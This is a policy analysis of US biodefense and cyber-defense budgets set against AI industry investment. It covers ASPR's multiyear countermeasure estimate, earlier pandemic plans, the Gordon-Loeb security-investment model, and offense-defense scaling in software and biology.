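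Moulange makes a similar case about biodefense, aimed at people who favor "defensive acceleration", the deliberate use of advanced AI to improve security. In Moulange's account, a government first picks an important area, then develops the technologies that favor defenders before the others, and finally makes sure that defenders become faster or more effective. Most people forget the last step, but as Moulange writes, "The tool isn't the defence." Researchers publish an AI model, announce that it will speed up vaccine development and move on, often without anyone asking whether vaccine developers wanted it, whether it beats what they already use, or whether they can get it running in less than a month.

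The remedies are mostly organizational. Funders should confirm that the intended users want a tool before paying for it and give them early versions to learn on. They should also measure the benefit, ideally in randomized trials. Researchers already run such trials to see whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, and Moulange would like similar trials with expert defenders. Government scientists working on anthrax should be among the first to get new models, but slow procurement and old computer systems may mean they get them later than most users.

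DARPA had $570,000 of its $1.4 million in prize money left when the bonus round that followed the AI Cyber Challenge ended. Theori, the team that came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure operators. More prize money would not have removed the obstacles. Some operators didn't understand how the system would work for them, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted it but could not get permission.

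Public budgets can also stay the same while the defense they buy gets worse. For example, BARDA cancelled mRNA vaccine projects in 2025, but its appropriation didn't change, so the ratio didn't either.

Money can make things worse if it goes to the wrong place. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations, used to pay people who reported flaws. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how AI-written reports of imaginary flaws swamped the project until it ended the rewards in February 2026. Later reports were much better but very numerous, and each one takes hours or days to assess. Stenberg, who leads curl, says a flaw is usually quick to fix once somebody has confirmed it.

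Better organization alone can't supply those hours, because skilled time costs money. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, notes that many of the projects facing this extra work have no reliable funding. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, paying customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 by about the same date. Anthropic explains that businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. Businesses also employ staff to make these repairs.

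Moulange's proposals need money too, for trials, computing and people to make a research tool usable, but the sums are small compared with the cost of a vaccine factory. Extra money seems to buy much more protection when someone is in place to use it. The ratio does not show whether anyone is.

### What the ratio is good for

The ratio is reasonable evidence about affordability. Doubling the budgets of both ASPR and CISA would cost $6.3 billion, which is less than 1 percent of what four companies are investing this year and about 0.09 percent of the roughly $7 trillion that the federal government spends. The country can afford to double them if there is a good case for it. The federal budget is the more relevant comparison because the companies' money is not Congress's to spend.

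The ratio is weaker evidence about political priorities, because politicians don't decide how much companies like Amazon invest. Choices within the federal budget are more revealing, because the same officials set all the amounts being compared. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested about $460 billion more for defense than in 2026 and about $470 million less for ASPR and CISA.

Changes in the ratio are easy to misread because they can come mostly from capex rather than defense budgets. The combined budgets of ASPR and CISA equaled about 1.6 percent of the four companies' capex in 2025 and 0.86 percent in 2026. The budgets shrank slightly, but about 95 percent of the fall came from higher capex. If falling share prices forced the companies to halve their spending, the ratio would double, even though the stockpile would hold no more doses and attackers would still have the open-weight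 models they had already downloaded.

The ratio cannot be used to set a spending target. There is no percentage of capex at which a country becomes safe, and 5 percent could be too much or far too little depending on what the money has to buy. Showing that defense is underfunded requires an estimate of what the necessary work would cost. For example, ASPR (2026) estimates that medical countermeasures will require $66.9 billion over five years and expects funding to fall short by half.

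## What costed plans say defense would need

Planners usually estimate the cost of defense by choosing which threats to prepare for, listing what the country would need against each one, and pricing each item. They then subtract what the government already spends from the total to get the funding gap.

Health agencies decide which vaccines, drugs and tests the country should have, and how many doses. For smallpox, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that replacing the stockpile's Jynneos vaccine will cost $120 million a year from fiscal 2027, and replacing capsules of the antiviral TPOXX another $72 million. With research, older vaccines and other purchases, smallpox defense would need about $1.7 billion over fiscal 2027 to 2029. Continuing the funding proposed for 2026 would supply about $0.8 billion, leaving a gap of $0.9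 billion.

The total depends heavily on the number of doses. Buying enough vaccine for every American would cost much more than buying enough to contain an outbreak in a few cities, even at the same price per dose.

### The 2026 countermeasure budget

The law requires ASPR to publish a five-year estimate for medical countermeasures every March. The July 2026 edition was the first since March 2024. The table gives that edition's figures in billions of dollars. BARDA's row includes Project BioShield and pandemic influenza, which have separate lines in ASPR's annual budget.

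| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 2.1 | 1.8 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| NIH | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CDC | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FDA | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 18.0 |

The five years add up to $66.9 billion. However, the 2025 column shows what Congress provided and the 2026 column shows what the president proposed, so only the last three years are estimates of need, and they total $53.5 billion. If funding stayed at the proposed 2026 level, the agencies would get about $20 billion over those three years, leaving a gap of $33.5 billion. BARDA accounts for 83 percent of the gap.

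The figures for 2027 to 2029 are professional-judgment estimates, in which agencies state what they need without regard to competing budget priorities. John Knox, ASPR's interim leader, wrote in a cover letter that the estimates do not replace the president's request. For 2027, the administration requested about $1.7 billion for the programs in BARDA's row, one-eighth of the $13.7 billion that ASPR says they need. The House bill would provide about $2.3 billion.

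The baseline for the gap is questionable in two ways, and their effects cancel out. Congress gave BARDA's programs and the stockpile about $675 million more for 2026 than the president had proposed, so the gap for them is smaller. But NIH's 2026 figure includes $1.7 billion for pandemic preparedness that ASPR elsewhere describes as professional judgment, so the gap for NIH may be larger. If the baseline instead uses the amounts Congress enacted for ASPR in 2026 and 2025 funding for the other agencies, the gap is still about $33 billion.

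The estimate leaves out the military's countermeasure programs, ASPR's work on domestic supply chains, and disease monitoring by the Department of Veterans Affairs. It also omits most of what hospitals and local health departments would need to receive supplies and treat people, although ASPR may add some of this in later editions. Fully funding the estimate could produce a good vaccine without enough nurses to give it. About $3.6 billion of the total is for chemical, radiological and nuclear threats rather than disease.

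### Why BARDA's figure jumps in one year

BARDA's estimated need in 2027 is almost eight times its proposed funding for 2026. The next table, in millions of dollars, shows where the increase comes from.

| Purpose | 2026 | 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and factories for many threats | 43 | 4,861 | 4,818 |
| Pandemic influenza | 300 | 4,810 | 4,510 |
| Administration and shared services | 347 | 1,461 | 1,114 |
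| Ebola and related viruses | 346 | 849 | 503 |
| Drug-resistant infections | 33 | 485 | 452 |
| Everything else | 714 | 1,269 | 555 |
| Total | 1,783 | 13,735 | 11,952 |

Influenza and the products for many threats make up 78 percent of the increase. The products for many threats include drugs that work against whole groups of viruses, tests that identify a microbe from its genes, and vaccine methods that developers can quickly adapt to a new disease. Some of the money would keep US factories ready to make these products. For influenza, BARDA would spend $1.8 billion on better vaccines, $1.5 billion on factories and their upkeep, and $0.9 billion on treatments. One goal is to have finished vaccine within 12 weeks after an influenza pandemic is declared.

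The jump between 2026 and 2027 occurs where the table switches from the president's proposal to the agencies' own judgment; the threat does not change so sharply. The previous edition, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2024), had a similar jump two years earlier, from $2.6 billion in fiscal 2024 to $11.2 billion in fiscal 2025. BARDA got $2.1 billion in 2025, and the next edition moved the jump to 2027. The estimate is best read as the price of a long list of unfunded work, and it is a poor guide to what BARDA could sensibly spend in any one year.

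The amounts for multi-threat products also fall from $4.9 billion in 2027 to $1.0 billion in 2028, then rise to $2.9 billion in 2029. Large upfront payments for new factories might explain this, but ASPR doesn't give a reason.

### Whether AI enters the estimate

ASPR mentions AI only as a tool that could speed up countermeasure development or improve diagnosis, not as a source of danger. Because it plans for deliberate attacks and previously unseen pathogens, much of the $22.5 billion for multi-threat products in the five-year total would also help against a virus designed with AI.

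AI still has no visible effect on the size of the estimate. A bottom-up total depends on which threats are listed and how many doses each requires. It does not account for the probability of an attack, so if AI doubled that probability, the total would stay the same unless planners added a threat or ordered more doses.

Other groups think AI should change the plans. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving new groups abilities that only state programs used to have. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, led by former senior US officials, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 and added AI as a sixteenth technology priority in the Apollo Program for Biodefense, its 2021 plan for ending pandemic threats.

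The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had access to a leading AI model. A better plan is far from a working weapon, so this is only partial evidence of danger. The commission's other main example is from 2025, when researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins. The redesigned proteins should still work, but their genetic sequences were missed by most of the programs that companies use to check DNA orders against lists of known pathogens and toxins.

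The commission wants better screening of DNA orders, secure facilities for testing AI models before release, and tools for tracing an engineered organism to its source. None of these is a medical countermeasure, so ASPR's $66.9 billion would cover little of this work. The commission doesn't estimate the cost, so neither document has a figure for the measures most specific to AI.

### What filling the gap would cost

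The sum is short:

- $53.5 billion needed − $20.0 billion at flat funding = $33.5 billion
- $33.5 billion ÷ 3 years = about $11.2 billion a year
- $11.2 billion ÷ $730 billion of capex in 2026 = 1.5 percent

The yearly gap is about 1.5 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. It equals about 0.16 percent of federal spending, or $33 per American. The administration's requested increase in defense spending for 2027, about $460 billion, is 41 times the gap.

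The gap would be $13.6 billion in 2027, $8.6 billion in 2028 and $11.3 billion in 2029. Costs would continue after that because vaccines expire and factories need upkeep. By 2029 the stockpile alone would need $2.3 billion a year, more than twice what it gets now. The United States could afford all of this, but the total doesn't show that every item on the list is worth buying.

### Earlier plans and what became of them

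ASPR's estimate is the latest of several. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* in January 2021, after consulting more than 125 experts. That September the Biden White House released its own plan, *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), which also called for an Apollo-style "Mission Control". It turned these ideas into a much larger budget request in *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). The main figure for the rest of the world comes from the G20 High Level Independent Panel, a panel of health and finance experts that the G20 group of large economies set up in 2021. The panel returned to the subject in *Closing the Deal* (2025).

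| Plan | Scope | Cost and period | Average per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Program for Biodefense, 2021 | 15 US technology priorities | About $10 billion a year, to 2030 | $10 billion | No dedicated program; AI added in 2026 without a price |
| American Pandemic Preparedness, 2021 | US vaccines, drugs, tests, early warning and public health, above existing spending | $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years | $6.5–9.3 billion | Congress did not fund the full plan |
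| Biden administration's request, 2022 | As above, with more for public health and foreign aid | $88.2 billion over 5 years | $17.6 billion | Congress did not enact it |
| G20 panel, 2021 and 2025 | International funding for work that protects many countries | At least $15 billion a year | $15 billion | Funding far below the target |
| ASPR's multiyear budget, 2026 | US civilian medical countermeasures, including existing spending | $53.5 billion over 3 years | $17.8 billion | 2027 funding still undecided |

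ASPR's annual average of $17.8 billion is not directly comparable with the 2021 White House plan's $6.5–9.3 billion, because ASPR's figure includes money that agencies already receive, while the plan's covers only new money. The closest match to the plan's figure is ASPR's funding gap of $11.2 billion a year.

Vaccines took the largest share of the 2021 plan, at $24.2 billion, followed by drugs at $11.8 billion and tests at $5 billion. The plan aimed to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat appearing, enough doses for the United States within 130 days, and enough for the world within 200. The White House noted that Pfizer and BioNTech's five factories would need about three years to make 20 billion doses. If research could cut the material in each dose by 90%, the same factories could do it in under four months. Such research could therefore save a great deal of money on factories,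 but nobody can know in advance whether it will work, which is one reason bottom-up estimates are so uncertain.

The request grew by $23 billion in six months mainly because its scope widened. The 2021 plan included about $12 billion for US public health, early warning and monitoring. In 2022, the White House asked for $28 billion for the CDC alone, some of it for work abroad, and another $6.5 billion for the State Department and the US Agency for International Development.

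Congress did not fund these plans. Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal* reported that officials hoped to start the 2021 plan with $15 billion from a spending bill then before Congress, but they never received that money. A year after the $88.2 billion request, HHS, the federal health department, lowered it to $20 billion over five years, and Congress did not enact that either. The smaller figure probably reflects what officials thought they could get, since the risk of a pandemic had not fallen by three-quarters in a year.

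International funding has also fallen short. The G20 High Level Independent Panel called for a new fund to raise $10 billion a year, but the resulting Pandemic Fund awarded less than $1 billion in total in its first two rounds. Outside donors paid for 78 percent of pandemic preparedness and response spending in low-income countries in 2022, and rich countries have since cut their aid.

In 2025 the G20 High Level Independent Panel recommended that every country spend at least 0.1 to 0.2 percent of its economic output on pandemic preparedness and response. For the United States that would be roughly $30–60 billion a year, well above even ASPR's estimate for 2027, although the benchmark covers far more than countermeasures. The panel also recommended that richer countries put at least 0.5 to 1 percent of their security and defense budgets toward countering biological threats. According to the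 White House budget office (OMB), the Pentagon accounted for 15 percent of US biodefense spending in fiscal 2022. That is about $1.8 billion, or a little over 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

Two recent outbreaks show how spending in advance can help countries respond quickly. Ethiopia confirmed its first Marburg outbreak on November 14, 2025. BARDA had already paid to develop an experimental vaccine, and Ethiopia began a trial of it on December 8, only 24 days later. The trial vaccinated 527 people, but the outbreak ended too soon to show whether the vaccine worked. When Bundibugyo ebolavirus caused an outbreak in 2026, no licensed vaccine existed for it, and ASPR was still planning to start developing countermeasures in July. The National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High-Level Independent Panel on Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* notes that there is no standing source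 of money to buy and stockpile products against the different Ebola species.

### Cyber defense has only partial estimates

Cyber defense has no close equivalent to the multiyear countermeasure budget, in which several agencies price a shared list of needs. Estimates exist for some parts of the problem, but they cover different periods and payers.

**Encryption.** A powerful quantum computer could break some of the encryption that protects government records. In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving priority federal systems to safer "post-quantum" methods would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate excludes military and intelligence systems classed as national security systems, and everything companies, states and cities would have to replace. An earlier deadline would raise the cost per year.

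**Health care.** At the end of 2024 the health department proposed stricter security rules for hospitals, clinics, insurers and their contractors. It estimated that they would cost $33 billion over five years, with about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Private organizations would pay most of this, and industry groups asked the Trump administration to withdraw the proposal. The estimate covers only the cost of complying with these rules, not the cost of keeping every hospital running through an attack.

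**Open-source software.** In 2022 the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation, two industry groups, published a plan to improve the security of widely used free software for about $150 million over two years. Companies pledged $30 million at the launch. Anthropic's scans later turned up 26,153 possible flaws by September 2026. If a specialist took two days to check and repair each one, at $1,000 a day, the total would be about $52 million. The two days are a guess, but even at ten days each the total would be about $260 million. Finding enough people who know the code may be harder than raising the money.

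**Telecommunications.** After Congress decided that small carriers should remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, the carriers applied for about $5.6 billion, of which the Federal Communications Commission approved $4.98 billion. Congress had provided $1.9 billion and did not authorize the other $3.08 billion until December 2024. In cyber defense, this comes closest to a bottom-up estimate that Congress eventually funded in full.

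There is no credible national total for the cost of securing water systems or old government software. For water, a rough calculation gives an order of magnitude. About 40,000 US community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. Giving each one $20,000 a year for a shared security specialist would cost $800 million a year, nearly a third of CISA's budget. This estimate assumes that enough specialists exist, and it excludes new equipment.

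Most available figures for old software measure the cost of running it rather than replacing it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that ten of the most critical aging federal systems together cost about $337 million a year to run. Most of the agencies had no complete plan for replacing them. A government-wide estimate of replacement costs would also overlap with the encryption estimate, because some old systems cannot use the new encryption methods and agencies will have to replace them anyway.

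A total of the available cyber figures would have little meaning because it would combine private compliance costs with federal budgets, count some replacements twice and leave out most small utilities.

### Who gains from a large estimate

Agencies have an interest in reporting large needs because a bigger funding gap helps justify a bigger budget. BARDA's budget line for management and administration would rise from $218 million to $708 million in 2027. Suppliers also gain from large estimates. An anthrax treatment may have only one manufacturer, so officials have no competing price to check the manufacturer's figures against.

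The estimates show some signs of restraint. ASPR reduced its estimates for four vaccines and treatments because earlier versions were out of line with what Congress usually provides and what manufacturers can make, so the stockpile's figure is lower than the cost of meeting its full requirements. Deliberate exaggeration is also less likely because the Trump administration wants to cut BARDA's budget, yet it published an estimate of the same order as the $79.5 billion that the Biden administration published in 2024 for an earlier five-year period.

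The document is careless in places, however. ASPR says the new total is $4 billion lower than the last one, but it is $12.6 billion lower than the March 2024 total. The cost of taking over and replacing BioShield products is $854 million in the text and $2.8 billion in a table. NIH warns that its own numbers are too high because they follow older research priorities. An outside auditor should check the list, as the communications commission checked the carriers' claims and cut them by 11 percent. Even if the auditor cut ASPR's gap in half, the remaining $5.6 billion a year would increase the agencies' current funding by more than 80 percent.

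Some critics doubt the threat as well as the cost estimates. In *Closing the Deal?*, von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue that recorded outbreaks have become more common partly because laboratories are better at detecting them. They also object that a widely used forecast of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics relies on disasters that predate modern antibiotics. The Brownstone Institute, which campaigned against COVID-19 lockdowns, supported their research, but the point about detection is reasonable and weakens the claim that natural outbreaks are becoming more frequent. It is much weaker evidence that preparation is unnecessary, since COVID-19 killed millions of people when antibiotics were available, and past natural outbreaks reveal little about the chance of a deliberate attack.

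Von Agris and colleagues are more convincing when they object that such estimates leave out other uses of the money. For example, the world spends about $3.9 billion a year on malaria, which kills people every day. Professional-judgment estimates exclude such comparisons by design.

The most practical criticism is that ASPR's list isn't a plan. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that responsibility is spread too widely and agencies' interests compete too much for the government to set clear priorities. ASPR does name respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as the most serious concerns. But BARDA's spending would rise almost eightfold, while the FDA's would stay at $234 million a year even though it has to review the resulting products. The health department also wound down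 22 mRNA vaccine projects less than a year before ASPR called for billions of dollars for faster and more adaptable vaccines.

Congress is very unlikely to provide the full amount, so it will probably have to choose what to fund first. An extra $1.05 billion in 2027 would bring the stockpile up to its estimated need for that year, or cover about a fifth of the increase BARDA wants for multi-threat products. Replacing expired smallpox vaccine protects against a known disease, while a new antiviral might protect against an unknown one or fail in trials. ASPR estimates the cost of both but doesn't say which Congress should buy first.

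## Economic models of how much defense is worth buying

An economist would choose between the smallpox vaccine and the new antiviral by comparing how much harm each prevents per dollar, and would set the whole budget the same way. A government should keep spending on defense until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss, which is the cost of an attack multiplied by its yearly probability. Spending beyond that point is too much, even if the threat is frightening.

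### When an attack becomes twice as likely

Suppose a cyberattack on a group of hospitals would cost $1 billion and has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. Suppose also that each $10 million of yearly security spending halves the remaining risk. AI then doubles the chance of an attack to 20 percent. The table shows the expected loss that each additional $10 million prevents, in millions of dollars.

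| Spending | Loss prevented at a 10% chance | Loss prevented at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 50 | 100 |
| Second $10 million | 25 | 50 |
| Third $10 million | 12.5 | 25 |
| Fourth $10 million | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Fifth $10 million | 3.1 | 6.3 |

The hospitals should buy three steps for $30 million at the lower chance and four steps for $40 million at the higher chance. The best budget rises by only a third when the threat doubles, because the fourth step halves the risk, bringing it back to its earlier level.

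The answer changes if AI also weakens the defenses. If each $10 million spent on defense removed only 4 percent of the risk, the first $10 million would prevent $8 million of loss, so the hospitals should not spend it, even with attacks twice as likely. They would do better to spend the money on backups or research on defenses that work.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known formal version of this reasoning comes from two professors at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer database. Their model has four parts:

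- *v*, the vulnerability, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more.
- *L* is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one.
- *z* is the amount the company invests.
- *S(z, v)*, the breach function, is the chance that an attack succeeds after the company has invested *z*.

The company chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

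net benefit = [*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar of security spending lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum lowers it to zero. They studied two families of functions for the chance of a breach after spending *z*, *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *v*^(α*z* + 1), where *v* is the chance without that spending and α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both, the best investment never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss *vL*, where *L* is the loss from a breach.

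The hospital example belongs to the second family and shows where the number comes from. If each dollar removes a fixed share *k* of the remaining risk, the best investment is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a fraction of the expected loss, that is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kvL*. This fraction peaks at 1/*e*, when *x* = *e*. Less is worth buying if defenses are weaker than that, and also if they are stronger, because a small budget then removes most of the risk. The hospitals' best budget was 30 percent of the expected loss before AI and 20 percent after.

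The 37 percent is a ceiling, though people often quote it as a recommendation. It applies to the loss a company would expect without the investment, so a government can't find its ceiling by taking 37 percent of reported cybercrime losses, which existing defenses have already reduced.

### Where the 37 percent limit fails

Gordon and Loeb did not prove that the limit holds for every breach function. Jan Willemson challenged it in a 2006 workshop paper, whose abstract appears in Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006). He constructed a case in which a company should spend up to 50 percent of the expected loss and, by relaxing the assumptions a little, others in which the right amount comes arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

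In a simple example, the expected loss is $100 million, and an investment of *z* million dollars leaves (1 − *z*/100)² of the risk. Spending $50 million leaves a quarter of the risk. At that point, the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so the best budget is $50 million, or half the initial expected loss.

Two mathematicians, Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge, later worked out independently when the limit holds. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) explains that it holds if the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) omits this condition and describes Baryshnikov's proof as fully general.

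The condition matters in practice because some defenses do little until they are nearly complete. If small telephone carriers had removed half of their Huawei and ZTE equipment, Chinese intelligence could still have used the rest. The last few replacements may remove most of the risk, so a budget well above 37 percent of the expected loss could be justified.

The original Gordon-Loeb model also sets a single budget for a steady threat, but attacks tend to come in waves. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) assumes that each attack makes another more likely soon afterwards, and finds that adjusting the budget as attacks come and go works better than keeping it constant.

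### Losses that fall on other people

In the Gordon-Loeb model, *L*, the loss from a breach, normally covers only what the company itself would lose. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow 2016) examines which losses *L* should include, a choice that can greatly change how much defense is worth buying.

A hypothetical small water utility faces a 5 percent chance each year of a serious attack, which would cost it $2 million in repairs and cost its customers another $38 million in illness and closed businesses. Each $100,000 added to its yearly security budget halves the remaining risk. The utility's own expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the first $100,000 of security would save it only $50,000, and it has no financial reason to spend anything. Including customers' losses, the expected loss is $2 million a year, and each of the first four $100,000 steps saves more than it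 costs, so the best budget is $400,000.

Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model in 2015 to include losses that a breach causes outside the firm. They found that, under the same kinds of breach function, these losses raise the best level of investment by at most 37 percent of the expected outside loss. In the model, this is the most extra spending that the public-good argument for government money can justify.

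### Preparing for a pandemic in advance

The most complete calculation of how much biodefense is worth buying covers vaccine factories. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) compares the cost of building vaccine capacity before a pandemic with the losses that capacity would prevent.

The model requires the odds of pandemics of every size, but large ones are too rare to estimate from recent history alone. It therefore uses an earlier study of 476 epidemics since 1600, 271 of which have records of both deaths and duration. The long record shows how severe epidemics are relative to one another, and the last 20 years, seven of which had a detectable epidemic, show how often they now occur. Together these put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1 percent.

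Severity, measured in deaths per thousand people per year, follows a generalized Pareto distribution. Most epidemics are tiny, but enormous ones are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. In a year with an epidemic, the chance that its severity exceeds *i* is roughly

0.38 × (1 + 1.41 × *i*/0.0113)^(−1/1.41)

When this parameter is 1 or more, as it is here at 1.41, the distribution's average is infinite unless something limits the worst case. Human extinction is the natural limit, at 1,000 deaths per thousand, but nobody has data near that level. Glennerster and colleagues chose a much lower cap of 17.8 deaths per thousand, based on the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, 100 million deaths over three years.

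With that cap, the formula implies about 240,000 deaths in an average year, a tenth of the 2.5 million in the forecast that von Agris and colleagues criticize. Pandemics at least as bad as COVID-19 account for about 87 percent of the 240,000. About a third of the 240,000 come from a pandemic at the cap, which has a yearly chance of around 1 in 1,800. That chance looks low, given that a pandemic that severe happened a century ago, and it reflects how quiet the last 20 years were by historical standards.

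The average number of deaths depends heavily on the cap. Doubling the cap would raise the average by a quarter, and removing it would multiply the average by about three and a half.

Glennerster and colleagues valued each life at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, and added lost output and lost schooling. The total came to $17.8 trillion for all future pandemics, equivalent to $712 billion a year at a 4 percent discount rate. Under other assumptions, the yearly figure ranged from about $350 billion to more than $2.1 trillion.

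The proposed program would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards. It would allow the world to vaccinate 70 percent of its population within six months of a new virus appearing. Compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing, it would bring a net gain of more than $500 billion, after allowing for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them.

Discounted at the same 4 percent rate, the program costs about $185 billion in present value. Even if expected losses were half as large, its benefits would still exceed its cost by more than $100 billion, so the case for it holds despite a fair amount of doubt about rare disasters. But the gain is only about 3 percent of the $17.8 trillion expected loss. Most of that loss would happen even with the program, so a government can't tell from the size of the expected loss how much it can usefully spend.

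A country that invests in advance leaves more of the world's emergency capacity for others, so each country is tempted to wait for others to invest. But countries would still benefit from investing alone. The United States would gain $61 billion from a program for its own population, and Brazil would gain $15 billion.

These figures are all based on past epidemics, so they contain almost no information about deliberate attacks. AI-assisted attacks would add to the losses, but the record since 1600 can't be used to estimate by how much.

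### What happens when both sides invest more

In the models so far, the probability of attack is fixed. But real attackers also invest, and AI makes both sides more productive. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked who benefits when both sides' investments grow together in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that the balance between offense and defense can change as both sides spend more. Earlier writers often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defense that cost $1 million, $6 million should beat a defense that cost $2 million. But a wall along half of a border is nearly useless, because invaders can walk around it. Doubling its length closes the border and makes the wall much more than twice as hard to overcome.

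They found the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of software flaws. Growth on both sides first helps the attacker, who can exploit more gaps, and later helps the defender, who eventually runs out of gaps to fill. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. It occurs when four conditions hold:

1. A defender who fully covers one point of attack can stop an attack there.
2. With enough money, the defender can cover every point.
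3. At lower levels of spending, some points remain open.
4. The attacker fails overall only if it fails at every point.

Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Interceptors packed around a ship would get in each other's way, so increasing both sides' arsenals keeps favoring the attacker.

### Software flaws

In the software model, a program has *N* flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use any flaw it has found that the defender has not. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

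The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. Fewer than one in five of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers had a fix by September 2026. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws, first assuming that defenders repair every flaw they find, then that they repair a fifth of the flaws they find.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair a fifth |
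|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 74 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help defenders. If defenders repair only one in five, better tools help attackers no matter how good the tools get. Better tools can eventually help defenders only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find. In this model, a dollar spent on repairs can be worth more than a dollar spent on discovery, and a government that pays only for scanning could make matters worse.

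In real software, attackers and defenders using similar AI tools may find the same flaws, which favors defenders because a flaw is useless to an attacker once it has been repaired. But programmers keep introducing new flaws as they write new code, so defenders have to find and repair flaws faster than they appear.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) judged that AI tends to favor cyber defenders on the margin. AI can watch a whole network around the clock and respond as fast as an automated attack. Defenders can also share data openly, which attackers usually can't.

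Withers gave three reasons why this could reverse. The first is the cost of running the best models. The price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, but the newest models remain expensive, and they do better the longer they run. If a thorough scan costs $500, a company with 10,000 systems has to pay $5 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick ten and pay $5,000. The second is that full automation could remove the months of human preparation that sophisticated attacks have needed. A fully automated AI could also work inside a victim's network without sending the attacker the messages that often expose intruders. The third is that AI makes mistakes, which a criminal can tolerate better than a hospital whose security system might shut down the wrong machine.

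Withers described the practical effects of frontier AI as largely incremental, a description that the discoveries of 2026 have made out of date. Withers's argument about cost still stands, and it also directly challenges the software model, because Withers thinks complex programs have an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws. If so, defenders would never run out of gaps to fill. Linus Torvalds's view that the number of new Linux patches may have peaked suggests otherwise, but it is one person's impression of one project.

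Probably no single conclusion holds for all of cyber defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that some will help attackers and others will help defenders.

### Pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attacks for later work. Their four conditions suggest that defenders are much worse off against these attacks than they are in software, at least when they rely on vaccines and drugs that each target one disease.

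The main difficulty in biodefense is covering every possible threat. There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and an attacker could alter one. Project BioShield covers 17 threats, some of them chemical or nuclear. Even when a threat is covered, stopping an attack is harder than in cyber defense. A software patch can reach millions of machines automatically within days, but health workers have to give even a good vaccine to each person individually, after the disease has begun to spread.

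In *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, concluded that biology gives attackers a distinct advantage. The summary lists five broad asymmetries, four of which favor attackers. Pathogens spread faster than the medicines against them and cost less to make. Attackers choose the pathogen, time and place, and they can keep trying after repeated failures, while a single failure by the defense may be catastrophic. Defenders' only advantage is better access to money, laboratories and open science, which could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

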